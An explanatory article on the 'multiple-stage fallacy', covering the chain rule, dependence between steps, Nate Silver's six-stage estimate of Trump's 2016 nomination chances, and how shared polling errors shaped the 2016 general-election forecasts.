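# The Multiple-Stage Fallacy: How Multiplying the Steps to an Outcome Can Understate Its Probability

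## What is the multiple-stage fallacy?

The multiple-stage fallacy is a proposed name for an error in estimating probabilities. A forecaster lists the steps required for an outcome, gives each a modest probability and multiplies the numbers together, getting a result that critics say is too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, named the error in 2016, when Donald Trump was close to winning a presidential nomination. The forecaster Nate Silver had put Trump's chance of winning it at 2% by multiplying six steps of 50% each. Critics have made the same charge against estimates on subjects as different as the revival of frozen bodies and the risk of an AI takeover.

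### Multiplying the steps

A commuter wants to be home by six. For that, her last meeting must end on time, the bus must come on schedule, and the road must be clear. In her experience, the meeting ends on time on 80% of days, the bus is punctual on 70%, and the road is clear on 70%. She multiplies these and gets 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.392, or about 39%. A list like hers, whose probabilities someone multiplies to estimate the probability of an outcome, is a *chain*. Each item is a *step* or *stage*, and the result, here 39%, is a *product estimate*.

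But the bus runs late mostly because the road is jammed, so when it arrives on time she can be fairly sure the road is clear, say 95% sure instead of the usual 70%. Out of 100 evenings, the meeting ends on time on 80. The meeting doesn't affect the bus, so the bus is on time on 70% of those 80 evenings, which is 56. The road is clear on 95% of those 56, which is about 53. Her real chance is therefore about 53%, well above the product estimate, even though all three of her original figures were right.

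What she had was the wrong kind of figure. The 70% for a clear road is a *marginal probability*, one that she judges without assuming that any other step has occurred. The 95% is a *conditional probability*, the probability of a step given that the earlier ones have occurred; the notation for "the probability of B given A" is P(B|A). The 53% is the *joint probability*, the chance that all the steps occur. An identity called the chain rule connects them. For three steps A, B and C:

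P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(B|A) is the share of cases with A that also have B, which is P(A and B) divided by P(A). In the same way, P(C|A and B) is P(A and B and C) divided by P(A and B). When P(A), P(B|A) and P(C|A and B) are multiplied, everything cancels except P(A and B and C). A fourth step D adds the term P(D|A and B and C), and each later step adds a term conditional on all the steps before it.

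Two steps are *independent* if learning that one occurred doesn't change the probability of the other, so that P(B|A) = P(B). The commuter's meeting and her bus are independent. If every step is independent of all the steps before it, the conditional probabilities equal the marginal ones, and she can safely multiply her everyday percentages. Otherwise the product of the marginal probabilities is wrong, unless the errors happen to cancel.

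Multiplying the marginal probabilities of two steps can give a result that is too low or too high. *Dependence* between the steps is positive if one makes the other more likely, as with the punctual bus and the clear road, and the product is then too low. Negative dependence makes the product too high. For example, if a player draws two cards from a full pack, each card considered alone has a 4 in 52 chance of being an ace, and squaring that gives 1 in 169. But after the first ace is drawn, only 3 aces remain among 51 cards, so the true chance of two aces is 1 in 221.

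When the stages have strong positive dependence, the error can grow without limit. Suppose a jar of jelly beans is equally likely to be all red, all green or all blue, and someone draws 100 beans from it. Each bean, judged by itself, has a 1/3 chance of being blue, and multiplying these chances gives (1/3)^100, or about 2 × 10^-48. The correct probability that all 100 are blue is 1/3, because if the first bean is blue, the rest are certain to be blue too, so the product is 1/3 × 1 × 1 × ... × 1. As before, every marginal probability in the wrong calculation was correct.

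A medical witness made the same mistake at the murder trial of Sally Clark, a solicitor convicted of killing her two baby sons. The witness put the chance of two cot deaths (sudden infant deaths with no apparent cause) in a family like hers at 1 in 73 million, by squaring an estimate for a single death that must have been about 1 in 8,500. In a letter about the case, the Royal Statistical Society (2002) called the calculation invalid because it would hold only if such deaths arose independently within families. The Law Gazette's *Odds boost for Clark* explained that there may be genetic or environmental reasons why a second death in the same family is much more likely than a first. If, for illustration, the risk after one death were 1 in 100, the joint probability would be about 1 in 850,000, some 85 times the figure the jury heard. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2003.

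### Yudkowsky's definition and the three faults

*The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a Facebook post by Yudkowsky from March 2016, defines the fallacy as listing several stages that need to happen on the way to a final outcome, assigning each a probability, multiplying, and ending up "with a small final answer". Read literally, this definition includes a forecaster who multiplies six correct conditional probabilities and gets a small number that is right. The mistakes are the three problems that Yudkowsky then lists as "at work in the usual Multiple-Stage Fallacy".

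Poor conditioning comes "first and foremost". A forecaster judging the fifth step has to assume a world in which the first four succeeded, and revise everything else to match. Yudkowsky suspects that people tend instead to base the fifth probability on their existing picture of the world, in which the early steps looked doubtful. Knowing the rule may not prevent this. According to Yudkowsky, imagining that something surprising has happened shifts a person's beliefs much less than watching it happen, so even a careful forecaster who tries to estimate conditional probabilities may give numbers too close to the marginal ones.

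Neglected alternatives are a different sort of problem, because here the product can be a perfectly good estimate of the wrong thing. A chain estimates a *conjunction*: all of these steps occur. But many outcomes are really a *disjunction*, in which it is enough that at least one of several routes works. In general,

P(outcome) = P(outcome, with every step occurring) + P(outcome, with some step failing)

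and a chain covers only the first term. Suppose the commuter could also take a fast train, which gets her home by six on 40% of the evenings when the bus plan breaks down. The bus plan still succeeds on 53 evenings in a hundred. The train rescues about 19 of the other 47, and her chance of being home in time is 72%. No amount of care over the three original probabilities would have turned up those 19 evenings. Yudkowsky did not think that this fault had played a critical part in Silver's estimate, but reported seeing it often elsewhere.

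The third fault is assigning middling probabilities. People are reluctant to give numbers near 0% or 100%, so they mark down a step that is almost certain. The discount is small in a single judgement and may even look prudent, but it compounds over a chain of steps. Ten steps that each deserve 98% have a joint probability of 82%, but a forecaster who gives each one only 80% gets 11%. This can happen even when the steps are fully independent and there is no other route to the outcome, so it is separate from the other two faults. Yudkowsky considers it especially dangerous for readers who have studied overconfidence, because they have learned to distrust figures like 90%.

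Yudkowsky adds that a sceptic who wants the answer to be low "will be tempted to list more 'stages'". Extra stages wouldn't lower the answer if the probabilities were accurate. If someone splits a step with a probability of 50% into five smaller ones, the five must still multiply to 50%, so they average about 87% each. The split lowers the answer only if the audience keeps giving the sort of number it would have given for a bigger step. At 70% each, the five smaller steps multiply to 17%. The sceptic can get this result just by proposing the list and letting readers fill in the probabilities.

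### Where the name came from

Yudkowsky had earlier called the error the "conjunction fallacy fallacy". The conjunction fallacy, a finding from psychology, is the tendency to judge a combination of events more probable than one of the events in it. The usual lesson is to be wary of detailed stories. Yudkowsky was criticizing people who overapplied this lesson by splitting any event into parts and invoking the conjunction fallacy to make it look improbable.

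The complaint is older than the 2016 post. It appears in the comments on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013), where "FAI" means friendly AI, or advanced AI that is good for humanity. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had broken Yudkowsky's argument into five claims. He doubted that any of them deserved a probability above 1/2, and he put the probability that all five were true at less than 1%. Yudkowsky replied that he worried in general about an "unpacking fallacy" or "conjunction fallacy fallacy". He said one could make the moon landing look impossible by listing many things that supposedly had to happen first, including some that sounded necessary beforehand but turned out not to be, and leaving out every alternative path.

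Christiano did not accept that this was a fallacy. He argued that most events that happened were unlikely beforehand, so a method that assigns them low probabilities may be working correctly. Similarly, an argument that any given lottery number will probably lose is sound even though it also applies to the winning number. He is right that an outcome's occurrence does not show that a low estimate of it was mistaken, but this reply fits some cases better than others. A low probability for one particular route to the moon, specified in detail years ahead, could well have been correct, while the same probability for a landing by any route would have been much too low. Christiano maintained that Yudkowsky's argument about economic growth, like the particular route to the moon, concerned a specific causal pathway, and that nobody could naturally write out its negation as a chain of steps.

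The old name was also ambiguous, since "conjunction fallacy fallacy" could equally mean a mistake made by the psychologists. Loosemore (2006) had already used the phrase that way in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, a mailing-list reply to Yudkowsky. Loosemore argued that people who seem to break the laws of probability in these experiments may only be reading the question as they would in ordinary conversation, which has nothing to do with chains of steps. In 2016 Yudkowsky changed the name and thanked a reader called Graehl for pointing out the ambiguity.

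### Is it a fallacy?

One reply to the idea of a multiple-stage fallacy is jokingly called the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", meaning the mistaken belief that equations like the chain rule are false. The chain rule is an identity, so the number of steps cannot by itself make an answer wrong. The jelly-bean chain, for example, has a hundred steps and gives exactly 1/3. If a product estimate is too low, the forecaster either set conditional probabilities too low or treated optional steps as required.

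Yudkowsky's list of faults is consistent with this, since the instruction to multiply conditional probabilities is the chain rule. Yet the post ends by advising against the method altogether, and Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles, quotes a blunter version in which Yudkowsky calls it "a doomed methodology". The disagreement is therefore about whether people can use the method well, not about the mathematics. Yudkowsky thinks hardly anyone can supply the right inputs, and that if a forecaster as skilled as Silver could not make the method work, others should not try. Defenders of the method think a warning about the inputs is enough.

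LessWrong's *Fallacies*, a reference page on the online forum where much of this argument has taken place, describes a fallacy as a way of thinking that someone claims leads easily to error. It also distinguishes informal fallacies, which can have a valid logical form and still give their conclusion no support. If multiplying stages is a fallacy, it must be an informal one. Arbital's entry is more cautious than its title, referring to a "purported" fallacy and an "alleged" problem.

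Several people who commented on Yudkowsky's post disliked the label more than the analysis. One objected that the name "seems to encourage equivocation", because it leaves unclear whether the fallacy is breaking an event into stages at all or making the particular mistakes on the list. This ambiguity lets a critic dismiss an argument just for having many steps, without showing which step has the wrong probability or which route to the outcome is missing.

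Yudkowsky called Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman agreed that people can mislead themselves and others by misusing the approach, but he still thought it was generally a good one because it makes a forecaster think through the steps of a large and uncertain question. He noted that Yudkowsky had given only two examples of it failing, and he wanted many more before deciding whether it tends to help or hurt.

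*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, takes the opposite view. It contends that breaking an outcome into stages gives systematically low answers even if the forecaster multiplies conditional probabilities, though its author was only 75% confident that the post's claims were largely correct. This disagreement is about the probabilities people actually assign when they try to follow the chain rule, so the rule itself cannot settle it.

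## Why did a six-stage argument give Trump a 2% chance of the nomination?

In August 2015, Donald Trump was leading the polls in a field of 17 candidates for the Republican presidential nomination. Nate Silver, the editor of FiveThirtyEight, a news site known for statistical forecasts, argued in "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom" that the lead would not last. Silver had called all 50 states correctly in the 2012 presidential election (Shenk, 2016, *Democracy's Revenge*). His article divided the path to the nomination into six stages. Trump had to hold the public's attention through the summer, survive heavier scrutiny in the autumn, do well in the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, outlast his rivals as the field thinned, collect delegates through the spring, and get past an endgame in which party leaders might try to block him.

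Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each of six stages. Multiplying those chances gives 1/64, or 1.6%, which he rounded up to 2%. In Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, Peter Bruce, the founder of a statistics school, objected that the choice of six stages was arbitrary. At 50% each, four stages would have given 6%, and seven less than 1%.

Silver had other reasons to doubt Trump besides the six stages. He described them ten years after the nomination in *How Trump conquered the Republican Party*, where he called his dismissal of Trump the biggest mistake of his career. In the 2012 contest, insurgents such as Herman Cain and Newt Gingrich had surged in the polls and then faded. The political science book *The Party Decides* had also persuaded him that party elites tend to get the nominee they want.

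Bettors were also sceptical of Trump's chances, but less so than Silver. On 6 August 2015, The Washington Times (2015) reported that the betting site Bovada had Trump as fourth favourite at 7/1, which implies a 12.5% chance. But bookmakers build a profit margin into their odds, and the implied chances of the seven candidates whose prices the newspaper listed add up to about 112%. Scaling them back to 100% gives Trump at most 11%, still several times Silver's figure.

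### The forecast meets the campaign

Silver raised his estimate slowly. In September it was about 5%, according to Shenk. In November he told the media to stop panicking about Trump's polls and put the chances at "higher than 0 but (considerably) less than 20 percent" (Business Insider, *NATE SILVER: 'We basically got the Republican race wrong'*). In December he added a note to the August article saying that the hardest hurdles were still ahead. By early January his estimate was 12 or 13% (Morris, 2016, *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*).

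By the August article's arithmetic, Trump's chance should have doubled with each stage he passed, because each pass removed one factor of 0.5. In early January nobody had voted and he had passed two stages at most, so his chance should have been 6% or less. Silver's own figure was already twice that. Bettors gave him a much higher chance. The Week's *Donald Trump is now the betting markets' favorite* reported that month that he led the betting on the Betfair exchange for the first time, at 34%.

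By mid-March Trump had passed four of the six stages, and the coin-flip arithmetic gave him 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Prediction markets gave him about three times as much. People in these markets trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 74 cents for a contract that pays $1 suggests a probability of roughly 74%. The economist David Rothschild combined prices from several markets and had Trump at 74% at the start of 15 March, a day of five Republican primaries, and at 80% by the end (*The prediction markets were right about Tuesday's primaries*, Rothschild 2016). Yudkowsky used the 74% figure to argue that Silver's logic had failed.

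The prices moved too much for anyone to treat 74% as the true probability. *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops* (Athavaley, 2016) reported that Trump stood at 44% on the PredictIt market on 1 April, down from 67% a week earlier. Betfair's bettors had him 12 points higher that day, at 56%, according to a passage by Silver that Political Wire (2016) reprinted. By 17 April Rothschild's combined figure was 62% (HuffPost, 2016). Still, even the lowest of these prices was well above 25%. Early in May, after Ted Cruz dropped out, Silver wrote that Trump was going to win.

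Yudkowsky guessed that the 74% must break down into something like a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and an 80% chance of then winning the convention. But the markets' own breakdown, in Rothschild's figures for the evening of 15 March, gave Trump a 64% chance of winning on the first ballot, which required a majority of the delegates, and a 16% chance of falling short and winning on a later one. A fifth of his combined 80% chance therefore came from winning without that majority. If passing the fifth stage means winning a majority of delegates, Silver's chain left this possibility out. The omission was not negligible, but it was small enough to fit Yudkowsky's statement that neglected alternatives played no critical part in this forecast.

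Silver thought bettors were overrating this route. On 1 April, Betfair's prices implied a 63% chance of a convention with several ballots, leaving at most a 37% chance that Trump would win on the first. An overall chance of 56% therefore required at least 19 points from later ballots, which meant Trump had to win about 30% of such conventions. Silver thought Trump was "probably screwed" if he missed on the first ballot. Trump got his majority, so the question was never tested.

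### A model with seven cards

All six of Silver's 50% figures could have been right, and his 2% could still have been far too low. You can check this with seven cards numbered 1 to 7.

A dealer shuffles the seven cards and deals one face down. This obstacle card stands for whatever held Trump back at every stage, such as Republican voters' willingness to follow their party's leaders. The dealer then lays out the other six in a row, one for each stage. Trump passes a stage if its card is higher than the obstacle card.

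At any one stage, considered alone, only two cards matter. Either is equally likely to be higher, so Trump's chance is 50%, as in the article. But he passes all six stages only if the obstacle is the lowest of the seven cards, which has a 1/7 chance, or 14%. This is about nine times the 1/64 you get by multiplying the six 50% chances.

Now suppose Trump has already passed four stages. This happens in one deal out of five, when the obstacle is the lowest of the first five cards. In 35 typical deals, he passes the first four stages 7 times and all six stages 5 times. So once he has passed four, his chance of passing the last two is 5/7, or 71%.

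| Stages already passed | Chance of passing all the rest, if each is a separate coin flip | Chance of passing all the rest, with a shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 14% |
| 1 | 3% | 29% |
| 2 | 6% | 43% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 57% |
| 4 | 25% | 71% |
| 5 | 50% | 86% |

The two columns differ because each success is evidence about the hidden card. The obstacle card averages 4 over all deals, but only 1⅓ over the deals in which Trump has passed four stages. His chance of passing the next stage therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and finally 6/7. Multiplying these six conditional probabilities gives exactly 1/7, as the chain rule requires. A coin has no hidden card, so four heads in a row don't change the chance of heads on the fifth toss.

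In the card game, no success causes another. A real campaign also has momentum, because winning one contest brings money and attention that help with the next. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016) named both effects in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, their critique of Silver's article. Success can also make the next stage harder, as Bruce pointed out. For instance, party leaders who ignored Trump in the summer might have fought him harder once he was close to winning.

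The card game shows how dependence can affect the result, but not how strong the dependence was in 2016. Its 71% is close to the market's 74% only by coincidence, since nobody fitted the game to election data. If six stages each have a 50% chance, the chance of passing all six can be anywhere from 0% to 50%. It is 50% if a single hidden fact decides every stage, and 0% if passing some stages always means failing another. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam conceded that the strength of the dependence was not understood, but argued that it could "completely dominate" the prediction. Their point counts against replacing the 2% with another confident figure, because even a forecaster who includes a shared factor of adjustable strength must choose how strong to make it.

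On a more generous reading, Silver's 50% for each *subsequent* stage could mean Trump's chance of surviving that stage given that he had survived the earlier ones. If so, the multiplication was valid and the mistake was in the inputs. Giving 50% to the last stage would then mean that Trump, having just won a string of primaries and collected his delegates, still had only an even chance of surviving the endgame. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had conditioned poorly in this way, judging the later stages as if Trump would still be the candidate he was in August 2015. Both readings give a Trump who has passed four stages the same 25% chance of the nomination.

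### Silver's explanation and Sam Wang's

Silver published a post-mortem, "How I Acted Like a Pundit and Screwed Up on Donald Trump", on 18 May 2016. He wrote that the early forecasts had not come from a statistical model, and that this "may have been most of the problem" (quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump*). He had turned his "subjective odds" into percentages, which made them look more precise than they were. According to Morris, Silver did not build a model because the modern system of choosing nominees dates only from 1972, which left him too little data.

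In an extract that a MetaFilter user posted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), Silver said that a forecast of 2% or 5% was too low, but that 10% or 15% "would have been entirely appropriate". A reader commenting on the website of Sam Wang, a Princeton neuroscientist who analyses election polls, gave the reasoning behind the lower part of that range. Silver had counted six or eight earlier candidates who resembled Trump, all of whom had lost. No wins in eight attempts would suggest a chance of zero, which is unreasonable on so little evidence. A standard correction is to add two imaginary candidates, one who won and one who lost. This gives one win in ten (10%) with eight precedents, or one in eight (12.5%) with six.

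This calculation has no stages. Silver replaced a bad estimate, made by multiplying probabilities, with a better one based directly on how similar candidates had fared. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam complained that he had blamed politics and the difficulty of the problem without explaining what was wrong with the six-stage calculation.

Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed that Silver had used no real model, but suspected that the new figure of 10 to 12% was just high enough to spare Silver embarrassment and just low enough to keep him credible. Wang also doubted that Silver would have published the revision if Trump had lost. Adding imaginary candidates is a textbook correction, which partly answers Wang's suspicion, but Silver still chose to use it. The reader who explained the method suggested that Silver might equally have started from the size of the field,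 which gave Trump a chance of about 1 in 16. If that starting point counts as 16 imaginary candidates with one winner, adding the eight real losers lowers the estimate to 1 in 24, or about 4%.

Wang (2016), in *Did data journalism lose*, argued that Silver's main fault was not believing the polls. He attributed this to motivated reasoning, which means rejecting evidence because it is unwelcome, and complained that FiveThirtyEight had retreated from the six stages "so gradually and grudgingly". Silver's remarks at the time fit this description. In a December 2015 interview with WNYC Studios, he argued that Trump's 25% among Republicans was only about 8% of the public, since just a quarter of people called themselves Republicans, and that it isn't hard to get 6% or 8% of people to say almost anything to a pollster. That may be a fair comment on Trump's popularity in the country, but almost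 all the people choosing the Republican nominee would be Republicans.

Wang had made this criticism before anyone voted. In *Thoughts on Faulty Priors*, Wang (2016) wrote that a commitment to *The Party Decides* had made it hard for analysts to accept the polls. Another of his January posts, Princeton Election Consortium's *The Second Phase of Realignment*, pointed out that Trump was the only candidate ranked first or second in all three of the national, Iowa and New Hampshire standings. Wang allowed that in July 2015 Trump's support might have been short-lived, and mostly criticized how analysts judged the months that followed.

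The diagnoses can be partly separated. If the theory about party elites was to blame, people who never multiplied any stages should also have rated Trump too low, and to some extent they did. Bovada's odds in August 2015 gave him a chance of 11% or less, behind three other candidates. According to Wang, the Upshot, the data section of the *New York Times*, was also slow to take him seriously. General scepticism could therefore have brought a forecaster down to around 10%, but multiplying the stages more easily explains the drop from there to 2%.

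### What one nomination can prove

Trump's nomination is evidence for estimates higher than 2%, but it does not refute the 2% forecast by itself, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. A 12% forecast gave his nomination six times the probability that the 2% forecast did, so a reader who had trusted the two equally should afterwards favour the 12% forecast by six to one. The same rule would favour a 98% forecast over both, even if the forecaster had no good reason for it.

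The example also suffers from selection bias, because nobody looks for six-stage arguments against candidates who lost. Yudkowsky wrote about the article in March 2016, when Trump was already the strong favourite, and admitted that it was too late to register a disagreement in advance. Silver had once made the opposite mistake. During the 2012 contest he criticised experts for being too sure that Herman Cain would fail, and Cain dropped out a month later. By his own account, Silver "over-learned" that lesson and became the overconfident expert himself.

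Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam proposed a check that Silver could have made on the day the article appeared. Every candidate had to keep the public's attention, withstand scrutiny, win early states and gather delegates. If each of the 17 had a 1/64 chance, their chances would add up to only 27%, although one of them was almost certain to be the nominee. So the coin-flip method cannot be right for every candidate. It could still have been right about Trump, because Silver believed that Trump faced more resistance than the others, and a candidate with the party's backing might have deserved 70% or 80% at each stage. But to make the check, Silver would have had to say how the other 98% was divided among the candidates and defend those figures alongside Trump's.

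Silver's 25% for a candidate who had passed four stages is a better target for criticism than the final result, because it can be compared with another probability rather than with the outcome of one uncertain event. Even so, the gap between 25% and the market's 74% was not necessarily all Silver's error. His 25% covered every way Trump might have passed the first four stages, including narrow escapes, whereas the market price reflected how he had actually passed them and which rivals were left. Trump's chances in a favourable case could therefore be well above the average. But this defence is limited. If Trump's position in March gave him a 74% chance, such positions could have made up at most about a third of the cases (25/74), and only if he had no chance in the rest. With PredictIt's 44% from 1 April, the maximum share rises to 57%, which makes the defence easier to believe.

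The market price also gives a rough measure of how much the last two stages contributed to the error. Replacing Silver's 25% for that pair with 74%, while keeping his 50% for each of the first four stages, raises the estimate from 1.6% to 4.6%. That is less than half of the 10% he later considered reasonable. Reaching 10% would also require raising Trump's chance of passing the first four stages from 6% to about 14%. Prices from March 2016 cannot be used to test that part of the estimate, because those stages were already over.

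## How did shared polling errors affect forecasts of the 2016 general election?

Nate Silver's six-stage estimate had given Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the nomination. By November 2016, Silver gave Trump a better chance of beating Hillary Clinton than other leading forecasters did. Sam Wang, who had faulted Silver for not believing the primary polls, put Clinton's chance at about 99%. Their forecasts used much the same polls and differed mainly because the two disagreed about how likely it was that polls in many states would be wrong in the same direction.

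### From state polls to a national forecast

A US presidential candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes to win. These votes are divided among the states, and nearly every state gives all of its electoral votes to the candidate who gets the most votes there. Forecasters average the recent polls in each state to estimate each candidate's chance of winning it. They then simulate the election many times on a computer, drawing a result for every state and adding up the electoral votes. HuffPost ran 10 million of these simulations, and Clinton won about 98% of them.

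Trump trailed, so he needed to win several states at once. On HuffPost's forecast page, Clinton had at least a 90% chance in states worth 273 electoral votes, and Trump had the same in states worth 191. That left Nevada, Florida, North Carolina, Ohio and Iowa, worth 74. Winning all five would have brought Trump only to 265, so he also had to win a state that looked safe for Clinton. Before allowing for any national trend, HuffPost gave him a 12% chance in Florida and less than 1% in each of Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. If those figures were right and the states were independent, his chance of winning the presidency was below half a percent.

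The chain rule holds for any set of events in any order, so it applies to these states even though they are not stages. They vote on the same day, and Trump did not have to win Pennsylvania to compete in Wisconsin. A forecaster can start with Pennsylvania and then estimate the chance of winning Wisconsin given a win there, or start with Wisconsin, and get the same joint probability. As in the card game, one win is evidence of a hidden factor, here a polling error that similar states may share, and need not cause another win. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, noted in Chance's *Epic Fail?* that television commentators readily grasped this on election night when Trump ran strongly in Pennsylvania.

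### Three states at 20% each

Suppose a trailing candidate has a 20% chance in each of three states. The chance of winning all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, if the results are independent, but 20% if the candidate wins either all three or none.

Real states fall between independence and perfect correlation. Suppose that in one election out of four, polls understate the candidate's support in every state, and the candidate's chance of winning each state is 65%. In the other three elections, it is 5%. The overall chance in each state is still 20%, but the chance of winning all three states is now 6.9%, more than eight times the 0.8% chance if the states were independent.

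| How the three states are related | Chance of winning all three | Chance of winning at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 49% |
| Polls share an error in one election out of four | 6.9% | 35% |
| Move as one | 20% | 20% |

The values in the last column fall as the dependence gets stronger. When upsets tend to happen together, a sweep is more likely, but so is an election with no upsets. Ignoring dependence therefore understates the chances of a candidate who needs every state and overstates the chances of a candidate who needs only one of them.

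Barnett did a similar calculation with real figures. FiveThirtyEight's final forecast gave Trump a 21.1% chance in Michigan, 23.0% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin. Multiplying these gives 1 in 125, coincidentally also 0.8%. But Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had voted for the same candidate in 10 of the previous 12 elections, which suggests a 16.7% chance that they would split. Trump's chances in the two states add up to 39.5%, a sum that counts the chance of winning both states twice and the chance of a split once. Subtracting the 16.7% and halving the rest gives an 11.4% chance that he would win both, three times the 3.8% obtained by treating the states as independent.

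Barnett then added Michigan, reasoning that it had voted with the other two states every time they agreed, and estimated a roughly 1 in 9 chance of winning all three. But in 1976 Michigan voted for Gerald Ford while the other two voted for Jimmy Carter, so a better estimate is about 1 in 10. The method is rough in any case, because even very different states vote alike in a landslide.

Barnett put Trump's chance of winning at least one of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin at about 1 in 3. Trump won 260 electoral votes elsewhere, so any one of the three states would have given him the presidency. Given those votes, a forecast that he had a nearly 3 in 10 chance of winning the election looks unsurprising.

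Leaving out dependence doesn't always produce a low probability. Barnett also built a forecast from Real Clear Politics polling averages that treated the states as independent, and Trump won 29% of the simulations. Those averages had him one state short of victory, with 266 electoral votes to 272. FiveThirtyEight's similar figure therefore isn't enough evidence on its own that it handled dependence correctly.

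### The final forecasts

FiveThirtyEight's last forecast gave Trump a 28.6% chance of winning, and The New York Times (2016) gave him 15%. HuffPost (2016) finished with Clinton at 98.2% and wrote that Trump had "essentially no path" to a majority. Wang's site, the Princeton Election Consortium, had given Clinton about 99%, but *Final Projections 2016* (Wang, 2016) gave her 93% after Wang revised the assumption about polling error.

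The forecasters also differed in how they handled errors shared by many states. FiveThirtyEight (2016) simulated national, regional and demographic polling errors. In one run Clinton might underperform across the Midwest, and in another Trump might gain among white evangelicals everywhere. A September article in The New York Times, *As Clinton-Trump Race Tightens, Here's How Forecast Models Differ* (2016), described the states as very correlated in FiveThirtyEight's model and much less correlated in Princeton's, with the Times's own model in between.

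| Forecast | Clinton's chance | Treatment of error common to many states |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 71% | National, regional and demographic errors, equivalent to about 4 points on the lead |
| The New York Times | 85% | States more correlated than in Princeton's model, less than in FiveThirtyEight's |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 99%, or 93% as revised | One national swing, typically under 1 point, or 1.1 as revised |
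| HuffPost | 98% | States correlated as in past elections, with a national miss based on the uncertainty of its national poll average |

### Too little correlation, or too small an error

A forecaster can understate a shared error in two ways. Suppose Clinton leads by 4.2 points in each of three states, and the polling error in her lead follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. Trump then has a 20% chance in each state. One forecaster uses the right standard deviation but treats the three states' errors as independent, and so gives Trump a 0.8% chance of winning all three. Another correctly assumes that the three states share the same error but uses a standard deviation of only 1.75 points. This gives Trump a 0.8% chance in each state and the same chance of winning all three.

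The two forecasters publish the same probability for the sweep, but they need different corrections. The first needs to treat the states' polling errors as correlated, while the second already treats them as perfectly correlated and needs to allow for a larger polling error.

HuffPost's main problem was that it allowed for too small a national polling error. It did correlate the states, using their Democratic vote shares from 1932 to 2012, and its simulations gave Trump about a 2% chance, compared with less than half a percent if the states had been independent. But it based the size of the national polling error on the uncertainty in its average of national polls. Adding more polls reduces that uncertainty, but it doesn't reduce an error that all pollsters share, such as reaching too few of one kind of voter. HuffPost also let some undecided voters break nationally towards one candidate,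 but this wasn't enough to compensate.

Four days before the vote, HuffPost explained that Clinton had never trailed in its averages for Michigan, Wisconsin or Pennsylvania, so its model had no basis for predicting disasters there. Steady polls suggest that a lead isn't random noise, but they are weak evidence against a shared error, because polls that all miss in the same direction can be just as steady. The article did mention the possibility of "nearly every single poll being wrong", but the forecast gave it very little weight.

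Wang's method makes the effect of error size easy to see because it comes down to a single number. Wang (2016), in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, described the method two days before the election. Wang first took the median poll in each of 56 contests (the states, the District of Columbia and five congressional districts) and combined them as if they were independent. Wang then calculated how far all the polls would have to move in the same direction to produce a tie. This distance, which Wang called the Meta-Margin, was 2.2 points in Clinton's favour by election morning. Finally, Wang estimated how far off the Meta-Margin might be, using a bell-shaped curve with fatter tails than a normal distribution (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom).

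With that curve and a 2.2-point lead, Clinton's chance is 99% if the typical shared error is half a point, 93% if it is 1.1 points, 82% if it is 2 points and 69% if it is 4 points. The 69% figure is close to FiveThirtyEight's 71%. Changing this one input, without changing the polls, can therefore produce almost the whole gap between the most and least confident forecasts.

Wang had chosen a figure below one point, and called the choice "an exercise in judgment, to put it mildly". Past results supported it. By Wang's calculation, the Meta-Margin had missed by an average of only 0.6 points over the previous six presidential elections, and Wang could find no precedent for a 5-point error across all the states. Drew Linzer, another forecaster, similarly argued in Votamatic's *Final 2016 Presidential Forecast* (2016) that systematic errors across states had historically been neither large nor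 common, and gave Clinton an 88% chance of winning. But six elections are a very small sample for judging how large polling errors can get.

### The post-mortems

In *Looking ahead*, written as the results came in, Wang (2016) admitted to misjudging the shared polling error "by a factor of five". State polls had understated Trump's position against Clinton by four points, the largest error in decades, according to *Why I had to eat a bug on CNN* (2016), an extract on Hot Air from an article by Wang. In a December post for the Princeton Election Consortium (2016), Wang wrote that the forecast had allowed for a shared error of less than one point, while FiveThirtyEight had allowed for about four, and recalled that the allowance had seemed "like a minor parameter at the time". It had been three points months before the election, but Wang had programmed it to shrink as the vote approached, and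 Clinton's estimated chance of winning rose as it shrank.

A reader suggested that the real mistake was to treat the states as independent in the first stage of the calculation. Wang (2016), in *Politics & Polls #20*, replied that the national swing applied later in the calculation moved all the states together. Wang conceded that this left out regional patterns, such as a polling error confined to the industrial Midwest, but blamed the forecast's failure on the four-point error and the small allowance for it. A larger allowance alone lowers the forecast to about 69%, which supports this explanation. As Wang also pointed out, it could never have made Trump the favourite, because widening the assumed error only moves the leader's chance towards 50%.

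The size of the polling error is better evidence against the 99% forecast than Trump's victory is. On Wang's curve, the polls had less than a 1% chance of overstating Clinton's lead by four points or more if the typical shared error is 0.8 points, and about a 20% chance if it is four points. This evidence is limited, though, because one election provides only one national polling error.

Writing in HuffPost, the site's forecaster defended the model's structure and blamed the data, but admitted to "way too much faith in polls" and conceded that Silver had been right about systematic errors. The defence is hard to accept because the forecaster chose how far to trust the polls when building the model.

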